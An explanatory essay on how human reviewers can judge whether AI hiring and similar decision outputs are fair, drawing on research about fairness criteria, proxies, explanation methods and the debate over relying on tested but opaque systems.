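# Judging whether an AI system's output is adequate when fairness and the reasoning behind it matter

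## What a reviewer of AI outputs has to judge

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, and many of them have a human reviewer make the final decision to accept, change or reject the system's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), this duty includes protecting fundamental rights as well as catching errors of accuracy. An output is adequate only if it meets every standard that applies in its context, and fairness is nearly always one of those standards when the decision concerns a person.

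Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case in which this is hard to do. Herbert, a human resources manager, is using a hiring system to help fill an important management position. The system recommends three applicants to keep in the running. April, a Black woman, is in the system's top ten but not among the three. Herbert had already reviewed those ten applications himself and placed her in his top three, because she has more relevant work experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, work experience abroad, and a foreign language that is useful for the job but not necessary. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and he could sensibly doubt them once a good system disagreed. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited this system as reliable, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs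 or biases, and this one doesn't explain its ranking.

A bug, or a bias against women of colour, may have pushed April down the list. Or the system may have used everything Herbert used and also detected a pattern he missed, that applicants with her combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert sees the same three names either way, so Baum and colleagues think he needs to know the system's reasons.

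Some failures are easier to detect. A system might reject an applicant for a driving job, with the stated reason that she has no heavy-goods licence, when a copy of the licence is in her file. The reviewer opens the file and overrules the system. This is an output check, in which he compares the output with his background knowledge, meaning what he knows about the case and the world without any information from inside the system. He doesn't need to know how the error came about. The same check doesn't help him in April's case, because a shortlist without her is plausible.

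### Why passing one standard does not imply passing another

The missing licence is a failure of accuracy. A hiring recommendation must also be based on considerations relevant to the job, treat applicants fairly and comply with the law, and an output can meet any of these standards while failing another. If a system predicts that a pregnant applicant will be on leave for part of her first year, the prediction may well be correct, but in many countries an employer who rejects her because of it breaks the law. Ranking applicants by the typeface of their résumés probably breaks no discrimination law if typeface has no connection with race, sex or another protected characteristic, but it is unfair to a better applicant who is ranked lower as a result.

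Fairness without competence is the less familiar combination. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) ran two experiments on eight public AI platforms using fictitious résumés. The first changed only the applicant's name, to see whether scores moved with perceived race and gender. The second used mismatched résumés and keyword manipulation to see whether the tools could tell relevant from irrelevant experience. Several models that looked relatively unbiased failed the second experiment. A tool that gives nearly every applicant the same score will show little or no gap between groups, even though it barely distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones.

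This audit is limited evidence because it is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used the free versions of models from mid-2025. The models were also not wholly unable to judge, since all thirteen variants gave significantly different ratings to the strong, middling and weak résumés. But even one tool that treats groups equally and judges résumés incompetently is enough to show that equal treatment is no evidence that a ranking means anything.

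Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" for both inaccuracy and unfairness, and treat the reviewer's task as detecting both. They add that detecting unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. The licence requires no such choice, because it can be checked against the file.

### The several demands inside "fairness"

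A reviewer can choose from many standards of fairness. In *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle*, Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) reviewed work from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology and sorted the requirements they found into eight "fairness desiderata". The hiring examples below illustrate their list but are not from the paper.

| Desideratum | What it asks for | Example from hiring |
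|---|---|---|
| Fairness understanding | Developers work out what fairness requires in this use and set concrete objectives | Before building the system, the employer decides which gaps between groups it will not tolerate |
| Data fairness | Developers find and address flaws in the data | They notice that the past hires in the training data include hardly any women managers |
| Formal fairness | The model satisfies a mathematical criterion | Black and white applicants reach the shortlist at similar rates |
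| Perceived fairness | The people affected see the system as fair, ideally for good reasons | Applicants who learn how the ranking works accept it |
| Fairness with human oversight | The human decision-maker can bring fairness to bear on the case | Herbert can recognise an unfair ranking and overrule it |
| Empowering fairness | The people affected can contest a decision or act to change it | April learns whom to contact and what counted against her |
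| Long-term fairness | Someone monitors the effects over time | The employer repeats its checks as the pool of applicants changes |
| Informational fairness | The people affected get truthful, understandable and relevant information about all of the above | The employer publishes its objectives and the system's known limits |

Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others. Deck and colleagues note that people may perceive a system as fair when it is not formally fair, and that it is usually mathematically impossible to meet all the formal criteria at once. They do not claim that the list is complete.

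Only one row of the table describes Herbert's own work. Other people dealt with the objectives and the training data, well or badly, before April applied, and he cannot fix either from a list of three names. An instruction to "check the outputs for fairness" therefore leaves him guessing what to check for. A numerical threshold does not entirely solve this problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the hypothetical example of a provider that tests for unfairness by setting minimum selection rates for minority groups. The employer's reviewer may see a rate below the minimum and still judge the process fair, and it is unclear whether the provider's interpretation binds the reviewer.

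Even formal fairness can mean two different things. Group fairness means that some statistic, such as the selection rate or the error rate, is equal across groups. Individual fairness means that people who are alike in the relevant respects are treated alike. April might complain that the system shortlists too few Black women, or that it ranked her below a man with the same record. Evidence for the first complaint might not help establish the second.

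### Where the evidence can come from

A reviewer can draw on the single output, on statistics over many outputs, and on information about the reasoning. Herbert has only the single output, which is enough to judge the missing licence and can reveal more with some technical help. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor for a university admissions system that runs immediately after each decision. It searches for hypothetical applicants who resemble the real one but whom the system would treat differently, and reports them while the human decision-maker can still act. In April's case, such a monitor might resubmit her file under a man's name, which would test whether the system treats her fairly as an individual without examining the system's inner workings.

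Group fairness, by contrast, does not show in any one decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, in which a person can override single outputs, from systemic oversight, which works on data that build up over days or weeks, and they give the monitoring of group fairness as an example of the longer-term kind. The usual statistic in American hiring is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of another, with four-fifths as the customary warning line. Webster cites an example from a commercial hiring platform, where Kassir and colleagues examined about 400,000 candidates and found a ratio of 0.93 for Black against white candidates and 0.98 for women against men. (Those researchers are affiliated with the platform.)

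A system can select applicants at equal rates by sex and by race and still treat some groups worse. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the system shortlists 20, 30, 30 and 20 of them respectively. Men and women both succeed at a rate of 25 per cent, as do Black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1. Yet a Black woman has only two-thirds the chance of a white woman or a Black man. An employer who checks sex and race separately will miss this gap. Checking them together would reveal how Black women fared in this pool, but not whether April in particular lost her place because of the gap.

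To find that out, someone needs the remaining kind of evidence, about which considerations produced the output and how the system weighed them. Using this evidence is called inspection of reasoning. With it, a reviewer could tell apart the two histories of April's ranking, which is impossible from her file and only partly possible from statistics.

### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of bias

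A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not ordinarily depend. A proxy is an unprotected feature that correlates with a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example, and adds that several features together, such as a person's browsing history, can reveal a protected attribute even when no single feature does. Deleting the "sex" column from the data therefore does not remove all the information about sex that a system can use.

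Bias is direct when a system relies on a protected attribute and indirect when it relies on a proxy for one. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) built both kinds into a loan-prediction model. One version marked down women, and another marked down graduates of women's colleges. A hiring system could do either. An employer may even discriminate by proxy on purpose, rejecting applicants by postal code to hide that it is rejecting an ethnic group, although accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025).

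Almost everything on a résumé correlates with something, so when does a feature count as a proxy? Average correlation is a poor guide, as Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues from the practice of lending. Imagine 1,000 applicants, half of them women, of whom ten mention a women's rowing team. Across the whole pool the correlation between that line and sex is only about 0.1, but for those ten people it gives their sex away completely, and a flexible model can pick them out. Sharma therefore tests the most revealing value of a feature. The test rests on Bayes' rule in the form

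posterior odds of membership = Bayes factor × prior odds of membership,

where the Bayes factor measures how strongly the value points to the group. A flat rule, "flag any value whose holders are 95 per cent likely to belong to the group", demands a Bayes factor of 19 if the group makes up half of the pool, and of about 614 if it makes up 3 per cent. Proxies for small minorities would slip through. Sharma holds the Bayes factor fixed instead. At 19, a value counts as a proxy for the 3 per cent minority once about 37 per cent of the people who share it are members.

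Somebody still has to pick the 19, because arithmetic can't determine which they should be. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, and Sharma reports general agreement that lenders may use them. In hiring, *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) recommends asking whether each item requested from applicants is relevant to their qualification or may work as a proxy. An item can be both, as when fluent Spanish helps in a job with Spanish-speaking customers but also correlates with ethnicity.

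The history of April's ranking has the same problem, though it looks harmless. Webster lists using employee tenure to measure success as a source of bias in hiring tools, because a group's tenure may reflect structural conditions and not job performance. If women managers left Herbert's company early because it seldom promoted them, a system that learned to predict early departure could score women lower based on features that correlate with sex, and its predictions might still be accurate.

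European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. These legal terms do not exactly match direct and indirect bias. For example, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), a decision based on a proxy that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination under UK law. The classification matters because, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, direct discrimination in EU law generally admits no "objective justification".

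### The main forms of explanation

To inspect the system's reasoning, Herbert needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the output. If April was ranked lower because of her sex, but the explanation includes only her likely early departure, he is worse off than he would be with no explanation.

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. Goyal and colleagues showed participants these scores as a bar chart, with bars pointing one way for features that favoured a loan applicant and the other way for features that counted against her. A chart for April might show a long favourable bar for "grades" and a longer unfavourable one for "university". Herbert would then have to work out for himself whether "university" was a proxy for something else.

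A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have changed if an input had been different. For example, April would have made the top three with two more years of management experience. Many such explanations can be true at once. Perhaps a different postal code would also have put her in the top three, in which case a tool that reports only the one about management experience leaves out the explanation Herbert most needs.

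Language models can also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer. Given April's file, a model might write that her career abroad suggests she will not stay long, and then rank her fifth. This is the easiest form to read, but the text is itself model output and may omit considerations that shaped the ranking.

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output. They may train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an applicant's sex from those numbers when the résumé does not mention it. If the probe succeeds, the information is present inside the model, but the ranking may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers can, for instance, alter those numbers and see whether April moves up.

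## When background knowledge is enough: the arguments

Reading a model's internal states takes time, access and specialist skill that Herbert does not have, so it matters whether he needs to know anything about the system's reasoning. Baum and colleagues argue that he does in a case like April's. Their opponents think a reviewer can rely on a well-tested system without knowing its reasons, much as patients rely on medicines that nobody fully understands.

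### The disagreement dilemma

Companies keep a human reviewer partly so that somebody can answer for a wrongful decision. According to Baum and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for doing something only if he is in a position to know that he is doing it. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If Herbert drops April on the advice of a biased system that he had good reason to trust, he knows that he is rejecting her but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

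Suppose the system gives him only a recommendation, with no explanation. If he already agrees with it, it doesn't change his decision. If he has conclusive reasons against it, as with the licence in the file, he overrules it, and his decision is again unchanged. The recommendation can improve his decision only when he disagrees with it and his own reasons are good but inconclusive. But then he cannot tell whether the system is biased or better informed than he is, so he has no ground for preferring either judgment, and his choice between them is arbitrary. The recommendation therefore either is useless to him or leaves him unable to make the responsible decision the company employs him to make.

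Even if Herbert, the reviewer, usually agrees with the system and troublesome cases are therefore rare, Baum and colleagues argue that the arrangement is pointless if the system helps him only when they agree. Herbert would then gain nothing from the system, and the company would gain nothing from him that full automation would not provide.

The claim that agreement adds nothing is too strong, though. Suppose Herbert judges 70 per cent of applicants correctly on a yes-or-no question, the system judges 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 56 per cent of the time and both wrong 6 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right in about 90 per cent of cases (0.56 ÷ 0.62). Agreement doesn't change his decision, but it gives him a good reason to stop deliberating.

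That gain disappears if the mistakes are not independent. A system trained on Herbert's past decisions would repeat Herbert's mistakes. This is a particular problem for fairness. If both underrate an applicant because of her sex, they will not disagree, and Herbert will have no reason to look again. The dilemma does not cover such applicants, since it applies only when a reviewer notices that something needs explaining.

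When Herbert and the system disagree, the choice between them may not be arbitrary. On the same figures, the system is right in about 63 per cent of disagreements (0.24 ÷ 0.38), which is a reason to follow it even if Herbert has no idea how it works. Baum and colleagues consider this objection and concede that a known difference in past performance eases the problem. But they answer that the two records may be equally good, and if both are right 80 per cent of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. They add that for a task such as finding the best applicant in a pool, it may be hard to establish anyone's record.

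The second answer is stronger. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but almost never how the people it rejected would have performed. A system that wrongly rejects women like April therefore leaves few visible failures. A record is also an average, so a system that judges 80 per cent of all applicants correctly may do much worse with an unusual group. Baum and colleagues give several reasons why testing can miss this: developers often have no data on attributes such as sexual orientation, overall statistics can look unproblematic while a bias persists, and an uncommon combination of features can produce a bad output from a thoroughly tested system. Even the least biased system possible might fail in a few fringe cases.

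Herbert can also sensibly keep April in without knowing which of the two judgments is right, because interviewing a fourth candidate takes an hour or so, whereas wrongly dropping her would deprive her of a chance at the job. This works only while one mistake is much less serious than the other, so it stops working at the last stage, when there is one post to fill. It also leaves open whether the system will treat the next woman with April's record the same way.

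So the argument holds in fewer cases than the paper suggests. The records must be equal or unknown, mistakes in both directions must be harmful, and the reviewer must have no way to check the answer itself. Reviewers can check many answers, even ones they could not have found alone.

### Answers that a reviewer can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide a particular case only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI system's recommendation. In the paper's model case, a person must say whether there is a way through a maze, and an AI system answers yes. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the system also draws a route, she can check the answer in seconds by tracing it, and she doesn't need to know how the system found it.

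Computer scientists know this asymmetry from problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding out whether this is possible may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but a finished colouring can be checked by looking at each link once.

The check need not be complete. Fok and Weld think that a route covering 90 per cent of the way would still save enough effort to be useful. The check may also show only that a particular route is bad. If the drawn route runs through a wall, there may still be another way through.

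The same style of explanation can let a reader verify an answer in one task but not in another. If a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it can highlight the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, and the reader can confirm the answer from those words alone. If it is asked whether a film review is favourable, it can answer yes and highlight a sentence praising the special effects, even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted sentence is in the review and is favourable, but the reader has to go through the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong.

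Fok and Weld compared 29 published results against this account. They counted a result as a success only if the person and system together did better than either would alone. All five results in which the explanation allowed verification were successes. Only three of the other 24 were, and in those three, people also succeeded when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

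Herbert's problem is closer to a variant of the maze that has three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A route to the recommended exit proves only that a person can get there. To check the recommendation, they would need the shortest routes to all three. Fok and Weld conjectured this but did not test it, though the same reasoning applies to a shortlist. Herbert cannot tell from the reasons for choosing three applicants that they are better than April unless he has the same information about her.

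Even then he could not finish the check, because applicants have no single measure, like the length of a route, by which to compare them. Competent recruiters can differ on whether four more years of management outweigh a foreign language. Psychologists who study groups distinguish "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from "judgmental" tasks, which do not. A group member who solves a mathematical puzzle can demonstrate the solution to the rest, but on a matter of judgment the group can only reach a consensus. Fok and Weld count decisions on loan applications and predictions of reoffending as judgmental. Hiring is judgmental too, and part of the answer also depends on the future, since nobody can verify today that April would leave within two years.

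An explanation can still expose a gross error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor should doubt the diagnosis. But Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because a wrong recommendation often comes with a credible reason. A recommendation can also be right when the reason given for it is bad, so a reviewer who finds a bad reason must still assess the case from the beginning.

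They conclude that for a single, isolated decision, whether an explanation allows verification matters more than whether it is faithful. This is persuasive for accuracy, since a correct route through the maze is correct however it was found. It does not extend to fairness, because whether the system marked April down for being a woman depends on how it produced the ranking, and checking the ranking against her file cannot settle that.

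For example, suppose two systems each give April 85 points for her record. One deducts ten points because she is a woman, and the other deducts ten because people with her combination of qualifications tend to leave early. Both arrive at 75, and if the third-placed applicant has 80, both leave her off the list. Herbert can't tell which system he is using from what he knows about April or recruitment, because the result is the same. He would see a difference only with another input. If the same file had a man's name, the system that penalises women would return 85, while the other would still return 75. A longer ranking might contain that comparison, if a man in second place and a woman in ninth had nearly the same record, but real applicants seldom match so closely.

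### The case for relying on tested systems

If reasons are so hard to verify, a reviewer might do better to ask for evidence that the system works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view for medicine. They define a black box as an algorithm whose steps no person or group of people can survey. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a doctor can still be justified in believing its results. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the justification comes from a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. For example, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends without being able to reconstruct the calculation.

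Under computational reliabilism, the evidence that a system is reliable includes formal methods, measured performance, the competence of the experts involved and the research practices behind the system. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would fail this standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Computational reliabilism therefore excludes some of the worst considerations without anyone inspecting the individual output, provided that somebody knows what the system measures.

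Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools provide what people want from them. To explain a skin-cancer classifier, engineers might build a second program that links its verdicts to the size, shape and colour of a mole. This gives the doctor an appealing picture, but she can't survey the second program any better than the classifier, so she has no good reason to believe that the picture represents what the classifier does.

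This objection is weaker than it looks, because those who raise it have already answered it. If testing can justify trust in a classifier that nobody can survey, it can also justify trust in an explanation program. Researchers can change the features named in the explanation and check whether the classifier's output changes too. Whether existing tools pass such tests is an empirical question.

A second argument for relying on tested systems concerns the reviewer. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods (decisions by statistical formula). If recruiters are like clinicians in this respect, Herbert's confidence in his own top three may deserve more suspicion than the system does. Buijsman also reports London's argument that where nobody understands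 the underlying causes well, insisting on an explainable but less accurate system harms patients, because some go undiagnosed and others undergo needless tests. This argument assumes that making a system explainable reduces its accuracy, but according to Buijsman, studies that looked for a clear trade-off have not found one.

On this view, fairness need not be an exception. Krishnan, whose position Buijsman also summarises, argues that developers can detect discrimination from the distribution of a system's outcomes and correct it with established techniques, all without an explanation. This is right about biases that show up in selection rates. But the method requires data on protected attributes, which developers often lack, and a finding about a group does not show whether the system treated April fairly.

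Fok and Weld are not reliabilists about explanation, but they arrive at a similar rule for when to defer. Suppose two loan applicants with identical files receive the same prediction, and one repays while the other defaults. It would be odd to call the lender's reliance on the system appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They therefore judge reliance by expected performance. A person who is right 60 per cent of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. But they point out that someone who defers on this basis can never do better than the system alone. Herbert would then be following the rule correctly but contributing nothing, which is one side of Baum and colleagues' dilemma.

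Durán and Jongsma, who are reliabilists, hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to be justified in acting, since she must still deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but challenge them on the gap between being justified in a belief and being justified in an action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say their commentators' two most prominent worries are whether computational reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency, and that it is necessary but not sufficient for trust. In hiring, the gap is wide. Suppose Herbert had excellent evidence that the system predicts early departures accurately. He would be justified in believing that April may leave soon, but he would still have to decide whether that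 is a fair reason to reject her, and he can't do that unless he knows it was the reason.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Human decision-makers are not transparent either. Herbert may be biased without knowing it, and the reasons he gives for his top three may have little to do with why he chose them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London, in Buijsman's summary, argues that AI systems should not have to meet a higher standard than people do.

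Buijsman accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but replies that others can at least assess a human explanation when they decide whether to agree. Because giving and following explanations is hard mental work, he infers that people would be unlikely to make a practice of it in important matters unless it improved their decisions. That inference is plausible but weak, because people also give reasons to persuade or to avoid blame. Baum and colleagues argue more simply that the same standard should apply to a human expert and to a system in the adviser's role. A human expert who advised against April would give reasons, so they think the system should too.

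One biased recruiter harms the applicants to one employer, while a biased hiring system that 500 employers use repeats the same bias in all of them, which is a reason to demand more of the system. But an auditor can submit April's file to the system a thousand times with small changes, without earlier versions affecting its answers, whereas Herbert would notice by the second copy. If the standard is good evidence that a decision-maker does not discriminate, software may be able to meet it through testing that no human could undergo. Neither point shows that a reviewer who sees one unexplained output has that evidence.

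### What follows if only outcomes matter

Arguments for reliability usually appeal to results. Buijsman compares them to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. He then argues that even people who care only about results have reason to want explanations, because results come from people and systems working together, so an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions.

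In one of his examples, an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They first judged each review alone, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could change their answer. In the control group, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system's help and 53.9 per cent of the time with it, because they kept their original answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they had stopped paying attention.

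Explanations would not necessarily have helped them. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, showing people feature attributions or counterfactual explanations has brought little or no improvement. But he observes that participants in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, and he takes this to mean that the tools gave them no understanding. If he is right, the failures are evidence about the tools and leave open whether understanding helps.

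That is a fair reading, but it leaves Herbert's positive claim with little support. He cites two studies, one of them on mazes, in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance and improved performance. In another, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it when its accuracy fell. These results fit Fok and Weld's account at least as well as his, since they favour explanations that let people check an answer. Herbert would need evidence that knowing how the system reasoned improves decisions when people can't check the answer, and these studies don't provide it.

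Buijsman separately argues that knowing a system's reasoning helps when mistakes come to light later. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and dispute only what the employer concluded from it. To do that, she needs to know the reasoning behind the conclusion, which she can't learn from a figure for the system's accuracy. Developers also repair a system more easily when they know why it failed. Sometimes they can guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman concedes that even a good diagnosis may not lead to a targeted repair, because developers have few ways of changing a model's behaviour other than retraining it.

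All of this depends on the facts of each case. If an opaque system still produces better results once we count the overlooked errors, inattentive reviewers and failed appeals, concern for outcomes, as Buijsman says, gives no reason to reject it.

### A duty to explain

Other philosophers think that people are owed explanations whatever the results. Buijsman surveys several proposed grounds for this duty. Vredenburgh bases it on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to argue her own case, plan under the rules that apply to her, and hold others accountable for mistakes. Vaassen appeals to autonomy, because people cannot shape their lives according to their own goals if they can't tell how decisions about them are reached. Chan, who writes about medicine, argues that a doctor who cannot explain a recommendation fails to respect the patient's dignity and autonomy. Lazar argues that those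 who use AI systems exercise power over others, and that in a democracy they must be able to show that they exercise it legitimately.

These grounds support different demands. Legitimacy might require only that an employer publish the system's purpose, its error rates, its known biases and the effectiveness of its human oversight. Buijsman notes that such information lets people object to a system as a whole but does little to help them challenge an individual decision. Self-advocacy requires more, because April would need to know what counted against her. The employer also owes this duty to April, whereas the disagreement dilemma concerns what Herbert needs. A company could fully explain the system's reasons to Herbert and tell April nothing, or send April a clear rejection letter whose reasons Herbert could not check.

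These arguments also do not establish that the explanation must come from inside the system. On Buijsman's view, a person is entitled to an explanation of the decision. If a human made the decision for their own reasons, they can give that explanation even when an opaque system helped at an earlier stage.

### When an output check suffices

Background knowledge is most clearly enough when a reviewer can check an output against every relevant standard by looking something up. Suppose an employee asks an AI system how much notice she must give, and it answers "three months" and points to a clause in her contract. Her manager can check the answer by reading the clause. He needs the right contract and enough knowledge to understand it, but no information about the system.

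Fairness can be just as easy to check when it concerns only the visible result. Suppose a hospital requires each nurse to work two weekends in every eight and allows nobody to work a day shift straight after a night shift. Anyone can count the weekends in a proposed rota. If the hospital also promises to give equal weight to everyone's requests for leave, counting is no longer enough, because two nurses who work the same number of weekends may have had their requests treated differently.

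When no direct check exists, a test record that covers the decision at hand can substitute for one. The record counts as background knowledge because it comes from outside the system. For example, a program that classifies skin lesions may have been tested against biopsies in patients with the same range of skin tones as those who will use the clinic. The biopsies provide the correct answer, even for lesions the program classified as harmless. If the doctor has no information about her patient that the program lacked, she can reasonably accept the classification, though it doesn't yet justify a treatment. Hiring systems rarely have such a record, because employers don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

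An output check may also suffice when the system only starts a process that a person completes on independent grounds. Buijsman describes a system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests hypotheses and further tests. Clinicians make the diagnosis and can justify it entirely from the test results. He also discusses a health insurer, first described by Zerilli and colleagues, whose system pays high-scoring claims automatically and passes the rest to employees who assess them without AI assistance. Every refusal is therefore made by an employee who can give reasons for it. The arrangement can still be unfair, because a group whose claims go to the employees more often will wait longer for its money, and nobody can see that from a single claim. It also doesn't carry over fully to hiring, because an insurer can pay every valid claim, but each applicant whom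 a system advances automatically leaves fewer interview places for people like April.

It is sometimes reasonable to act on an AI system's output even when nobody can show that it is adequate. Baum and colleagues mention film recommendations, which may well be discriminatory but matter too little to justify reviewing each one. They also allow that a self-driving car might act without human approval if it is clearly safer than a human driver and an emergency leaves no time for an explanation. They do not extend this to autonomous weapons, where they consider the stakes too high.

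## What a reviewer needs to know about the reasoning

Two different rules for scoring job applicants can give the same score, so a reviewer can't tell from one score which rule produced it. Scorer A gives 2 points for each year of experience and 3 for a degree. Scorer B gives 2 points for each year and 5 for a degree, but deducts 2 if the applicant went to a women's college. A graduate of a women's college with four years' experience gets 8 + 3 = 11 from A and 8 + 5 − 2 = 11 from B.

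As with April's 75 points, the score alone doesn't show which rule produced it, but resubmitting the file with changes reveals more.

| Version of her file | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 11 | 11 |
| Recorded gender changed to male | 11 | 11 |
| Women's college changed to another college | 11 | 13 |
| One more year of experience | 13 | 13 |

Changing the gender field affects neither score because neither rule uses it, so a reviewer who ran only that test would pass both scorers. Changing the college shows that B's score depends on it. The difference between the rules matters to her even though both give her 11, because a man with four years' experience and a degree from elsewhere gets 11 from A and 13 from B.

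Anyone who can read rule B will notice the deduction immediately. To find it without reading the rule, a reviewer has to think of changing the college, out of everything in the file. Even with only twenty yes-or-no features, there are more than a million ways to alter a file, so it helps to know where to look.

### Reasons, and disagreements about them

Baum and colleagues recommend a "reason explanation" so that Herbert can compare his reasons for shortlisting April with the system's reasons against it. This kind of explanation draws on two concepts from the philosophy of action. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone relied on, whether or not it is true or relevant. If a recruiter hires a man because she believes he speaks Japanese, that is her motivating reason even if he doesn't speak it.

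Because systems make mistakes, an explanation should report the system's motivating reasons, so that the reviewer can compare them with the normative ones. Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a system's motivating reason if it helped determine the output, without implying that the system is aware of it. Attendance at a women's college is therefore one of Scorer B's motivating reasons, but it is not a normative reason against anyone.

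Herbert and the system may disagree about the facts, meaning that they have different information about April or different degrees of certainty about it. If the system's data list April as having less experience than the other applicants, the explanation has to include the figure the system used. Herbert can then check it against her file and correct whichever is wrong.

In a disagreement of relation, people accept the same facts but give them different roles. They may disagree about how much weight a fact deserves, as A and B do about a degree, or about whether it is a reason at all. They may also disagree about facts that modify other reasons. A disabler cancels a reason, an attenuator weakens it, and an intensifier strengthens it.

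Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on April's case in which Yale admitted her because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, meaning the Yale degree no longer counts in her favour, and also as a reason against hiring her, since it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has low morals in this version, agrees that the bribe cancels the degree but thinks it is a reason to hire her, because a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. Suppose he learns only that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale. He then knows that the bribe mattered, but not whether it cancelled the degree, which he accepts, counted against her, which he rejects, or both.

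Scorer B gives a numerical example of the same ambiguity. A variant could deduct nothing for attending a women's college but give only 3 points for a degree from one. The college would then be an attenuator, and every graduate would get the same score as before. The scores would differ only for someone who left a women's college without a degree. With four years' experience, she would get 8 − 2 = 6 from the original and 8 from the variant. A reviewer of the variant could ask for evidence that these degrees are worth less. The original's deduction can't be a judgment about the degree, because it also applies to people without one.

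To settle both kinds of disagreement, an explanation therefore has to state the facts the system assumed, which of them counted for and against the recommendation, how strongly each counted, and which facts modified which reasons. Baum and colleagues also want explanations to be short, and say that most need to mention only the most relevant reasons. This is risky when fairness matters. Scorer B's deduction is its smallest consideration, at 2 points, compared with 5 for the degree and 8 for experience. An explanation that named only the two largest considerations would list experience and the degree for both scorers, omitting the deduction. Baum and colleagues accept that relevance depends on more than weight, and leave open how to determine it. A suspect consideration is relevant to a fairness check even if it has little weight.

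Herbert also needs enough background knowledge to recognise a suspect consideration in the explanation. If the explanation lists April's university, hobbies and postal code as major factors, he may realise that the university is a historically Black one and that most people in the neighbourhood are Black. He can then check whether the system gives similar ratings to applicants with otherwise similar profiles. Baum and colleagues concede that this gives him grounds for suspicion, not certainty, and that a reviewer who knows nothing about proxies may see nothing wrong.

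Many systems contain no rule as easy to read as rule B. Their calculations may not correspond to separate reasons, or may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar inputs, and reading the reasons off that model. A tool called LIME already works in roughly this way. It can show, for example, that a program labelled a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it. Experiments are needed to test whether such explanations are faithful.

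### What the system would have done had she been a man

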